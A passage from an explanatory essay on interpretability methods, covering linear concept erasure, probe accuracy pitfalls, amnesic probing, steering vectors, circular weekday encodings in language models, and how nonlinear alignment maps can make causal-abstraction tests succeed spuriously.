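If a concept only shifts the mean of the activations, linear erasure removes the shift and leaves the same distribution in every class, so no probe can recover the concept. Accuracy above chance after linear erasure is therefore evidence against the null hypothesis behind the shuffled-residual surrogates. It does not measure how much a linear probe missed in the original activations.

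The next table compares the two quantities for a balanced yes/no concept, assuming unlimited data. The first two rows use earlier examples. In the "two copies" example, one coordinate is +1 or −1 depending on the class, and another has a random sign and a magnitude of 1 in one class and 3 in the other.

| Example | Missed by a linear probe | Left after linear erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Two-bit equality | 1 bit | 1 bit |
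| ±3 residuals | about 0.93 bits | 0 bits |
| Two copies | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Gaussian classes, shared covariance | 0 bits | 0 bits |

In the ±3 example, the activation has only one coordinate, so erasure deletes it completely and the leftover accuracy is at chance, even though a linear probe had missed most of the information. In the "two copies" example, a linear probe reads the concept perfectly from the first coordinate, but erasure leaves the copy stored in the size of the second coordinate.

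The 99% accuracy that Ravfogel and colleagues found after linear erasure shows that gender affects more than the mean of the activations. The information that remains may duplicate what a linear probe could already read. To find out whether the linear probe missed anything, we would have to compare it with a nonlinear probe on the unedited activations.

The edit can also produce misleading scores if it uses the label of the activation it is editing, because it can then add information about the concept. LEACE does not use that label, so by the data-processing inequality it cannot add such information. For example, suppose a coordinate is 1 in 40% of cases in class A and 60% of cases in class B, and 0 otherwise. It contains only 0.03 bits of information about the class. If we subtract each class's mean, class A has the values −0.4 and 0.6 and class B has −0.6 and 0.4. The means now match,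 but a nonlinear probe can identify the class every time.

Simai and colleagues saw this effect in language models. New probes distinguished toxic from non-toxic prompts with 86.8% accuracy on the original activations of Qwen2.5-7B, and with 99.2% accuracy after an edit that matched the class means. A similar edit to gender in Llama-2-7B raised accuracy from 78.1% to 93.8%. These increases must come from moving activations by amounts that depended on the label, because moving every activation by the same vector could not have made the classes easier to separate.

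An edit that also matched the covariances lowered the probe's accuracy on toxicity to 71.3%. But when Simai and colleagues inverted the edit and trained another probe, accuracy returned to 84.9%. The edited activations still contained most of the information that the first probe had missed.

Fitting the eraser to the training and test data together can push a linear probe's accuracy below chance. If the class means are equal over the whole dataset and we split it into equal halves, any random difference between the means in one half will be reversed in the other. A probe that learns the difference in the training half will then tend to be wrong on the test half. Fitting the eraser to the training data alone avoids this.

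### Testing whether the network uses the concept

None of these probe scores show whether the network uses the concept. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) tested this by training networks on some tasks that required a property, such as tense or whether the subject is singular or plural, and others that didn't. Probes recovered the property about equally well in both cases, even when the networks learned their word embeddings from scratch.

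Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, proposed a way to test whether a model uses a property encoded in its activations. They erased the property from BERT's activations, let the network continue from the edited activations, and measured how much its word predictions changed. A probe's accuracy on a property did not predict how much erasing that property changed the predictions.

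Their erasure method, iterative nullspace projection, trains a linear classifier, deletes the directions it uses, and repeats. *LEACE* reports a replication for parts of speech. After 20 rounds, the older method had deleted 360 dimensions, but a classifier could still do better than guessing the most common part of speech. LEACE needed to remove only 17 dimensions. The older method had its largest effect at layer 6, whereas LEACE had little effect until layer 8 and its largest at layer 11. Much of the original effect may therefore have come from deleting unrelated information. The broader conclusion still held, because linear probes predicted parts of speech best in earlier layers than the one where erasure had the largest effect.

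*LEACE* also describes an experiment that erased part-of-speech information from every layer of several language models, one layer after another. The table gives the prediction loss in bits per byte of text, where lower is better. The control removed the same number of random directions.

| Model | Unedited | Random directions removed | Parts of speech erased | Word frequencies only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
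| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 2.90 |
| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 0.70 | 0.72 | 2.25 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 2.66 |

This is good evidence that the models use linearly encoded information about parts of speech. Any nonlinear traces that survived were not enough to keep the models working normally. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because in three of the four Pythia models tested, including the largest, the loss was higher than that of a baseline that uses only token frequencies. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should do at least as well as that baseline, so part of the increase probably comes from giving the later layers activations unlike any they received in training.

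We could test whether a network uses the nonlinear part by comparing how linear and nonlinear erasure affect the network's own predictions. Akbari et al. and Simai et al. instead measured erasure with newly trained classifiers, which shows what information remains but not what the network does with it.

Steering experiments come closer. In these, researchers edit a model's activations as it writes to change its behaviour. Simai and colleagues used their decoder to make toxic activations non-toxic in Qwen2.5-7B, and compared this nonlinear edit with three affine ones. The unedited model's text had an average toxicity of 0.163. When they adjusted each method to keep the text about equally close to the prompt's topic, toxicity fell to 0.074 with the nonlinear edit and to 0.076–0.095 with the affine ones. At the strongest setting, the nonlinear edit and the best affine one both reduced toxicity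 to 0.018, but the nonlinear edit produced more fluent text.

The nonlinear edit thus had only a small advantage. But Simai and colleagues edited the final activation, which the model maps linearly to token scores, so nonlinear structure should matter least there. An edit at an earlier layer would be a better test because many nonlinear steps would follow it.

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied the simplest kind of steering, which adds one fixed vector to the activations. Across 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B-Chat, steering worked more reliably when activations with and without the behaviour were well separated along that vector. Braun attributes the failures to behaviours whose encoding a single direction does not approximate well. Nonlinear encoding would explain the failures, but so would a behaviour that the model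 represents only weakly, or examples that have little in common.

### Circular codes for weekdays and months

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) reports an encoding that needs more than one direction. In GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, the activations for the days of the week lie around a circle, and so do those for the months. Using interventions, the study found that Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B rely on these circles for calendar arithmetic, such as finding the day that comes a certain number of days after another.

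A circle suits this task because adding days becomes a rotation, and Sunday is next to Monday. Suppose day $k$, counting from 0 for Monday, has the activation

$$h_k = \left(\cos\frac{2\pi k}{7},\; \sin\frac{2\pi k}{7}\right).$$

One coordinate cannot represent this arrangement without separating two neighbouring days, so the code needs two dimensions. A linear probe can still detect each day. For Monday, it can use the first coordinate, which is 1 for Monday and at most 0.62 for any other day. A rotated coordinate works the same way for each of the other days, because a straight line can separate any one point on the circle from the rest.

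Again, whether a linear probe succeeds depends on the label. A probe can detect "weekend" with one threshold because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours, but it cannot detect "Monday, Wednesday or Friday" this way because those days alternate with others. A linear regression that predicts the day as a number from 1 to 7 explains only 66% of the variance, even though seven linear classifiers could identify all the days perfectly.

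The circle is also a realistic case in which leftover accuracy overstates what a linear probe missed. Linear erasure of "Monday" removes the first coordinate. In the second coordinate, Monday is at 0 and every other day is at least 0.43 above or below it. The class means are equal, but a nonlinear probe can still identify Monday every time. The linear probe could already do this before the edit.

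*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) re-examines Llama-3.1-8B and questions whether the days really form a ring. It uses 6,720 sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves," covering every pair of days and five levels of relative confidence. If the model represented time as a position on a ring, uncertainty between two days might move the activation around the edge, whereas if each day had its own spoke, a mixture of two days would fall inside the ring. The difference is clearest for days that are far apart, because the midpoint of a straight line between days three apart is only 0.22 of the radius from the centre, compared with 0.90 for neighbouring days. A linear probe could read the individual days in either case.

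### When a nonlinear map can fit any algorithm

A linear map can isolate the plane that contains the weekday circle, so researchers can change a day's position with a simple edit. To edit an unknown nonlinear encoding, they would first have to learn a map that reveals it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a map can make almost any explanation of a network appear correct.

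They studied causal abstraction, which tests whether a network implements a proposed algorithm. One of their tasks has four inputs and asks whether "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" have the same truth value. A natural algorithm computes the two equalities and then compares them, and this comparison is the two-bit equality concept again.

To test whether a network works this way, researchers use an interchange intervention:

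1. Run the network on two different inputs and record the activations at one layer.
2. Apply an invertible "alignment map" to both activations, and choose some of the new coordinates to represent the first equality.
3. Copy those coordinates from the second activation into the first, undo the map, and let the network continue.
4. Check whether its output is what the algorithm would give if the first equality had come from the second input.

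The interchange accuracy is the share of tests in which the outputs match. Researchers train the alignment map to maximize this share. They usually require the map to be linear, which assumes that the network encodes the algorithm's variables linearly.

Sutter and colleagues proved that without such a restriction, a perfect map exists for any algorithm and any network under five assumptions:

- The set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text.
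- Different inputs always produce different activations at every layer, much as Nikolaou and colleagues proved for language models.
- At every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to match the order of the algorithm's steps.
- The network solves the task.

The proof shows why this tells us little. Since each activation identifies its input, the map can work like a lookup table that assigns each activation the values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After the swap, the map sends the new combination of values to an activation that produces the required output, and it can do this almost regardless of how the network itself computes the answer.

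A lookup table might be impossible to learn in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained nonlinear maps. These were nearly perfect at every layer of a small network trained on the equality task. Linear maps worked much worse at the third layer than at earlier ones, which had looked like evidence about where the network stores the equalities. Nonlinear maps also had an interchange accuracy of over 80% on a network with random weights.

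The results were more striking for language models, which had to complete sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" with the right name. Sutter and colleagues tested an algorithm that uses the order of the names to choose the answer. In Pythia models with random weights, nonlinear maps reached an interchange accuracy of 100%, although these models cannot do the task. The theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that the network solves the task. The map probably learned to do the task itself. Training adjusts the map until the network produces the right output, so the map can learn to recognise the order of the names and move the activation to a point where the network outputs the right name. An edit can therefore supply the answer rather than show that the model had computed it, as with the function vectors described earlier.

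For linear maps, by contrast, interchange accuracy in a 410-million-parameter Pythia model rose during training at about the same time as the model's own accuracy. Sutter and colleagues say this inclines them to favour linear encoding here, but they know of no formal justification. The linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may also have learned part of the task.

Their own experiments show the strongest limit on their result. The nonlinear maps worked on new sentences with familiar names but failed on sentences with names absent from training. A map that had captured how the model represents the order of names should have worked for any names. Testing on new names would therefore have exposed the false explanation in this case, although a map could in principle generalise and still perform the computation in place of the model.

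The results also depend on the map's complexity. With eight layers, the map was nearly perfect throughout the 410-million-parameter model's training, including at the start. With one or two layers, it became perfect only later, so its success depended on something the model had learned. Researchers can use a randomly initialised model to measure what a map can achieve by itself, much as they do for probes. Sutter and colleagues also cite earlier work by Arora and colleagues that applied Hewitt and Liang's control tasks to these interventions. Before concluding that a network uses nonlinearly encoded information, researchers should show that a map of the same complexity fails on the random model and that the trained model's map works on unfamiliar names.
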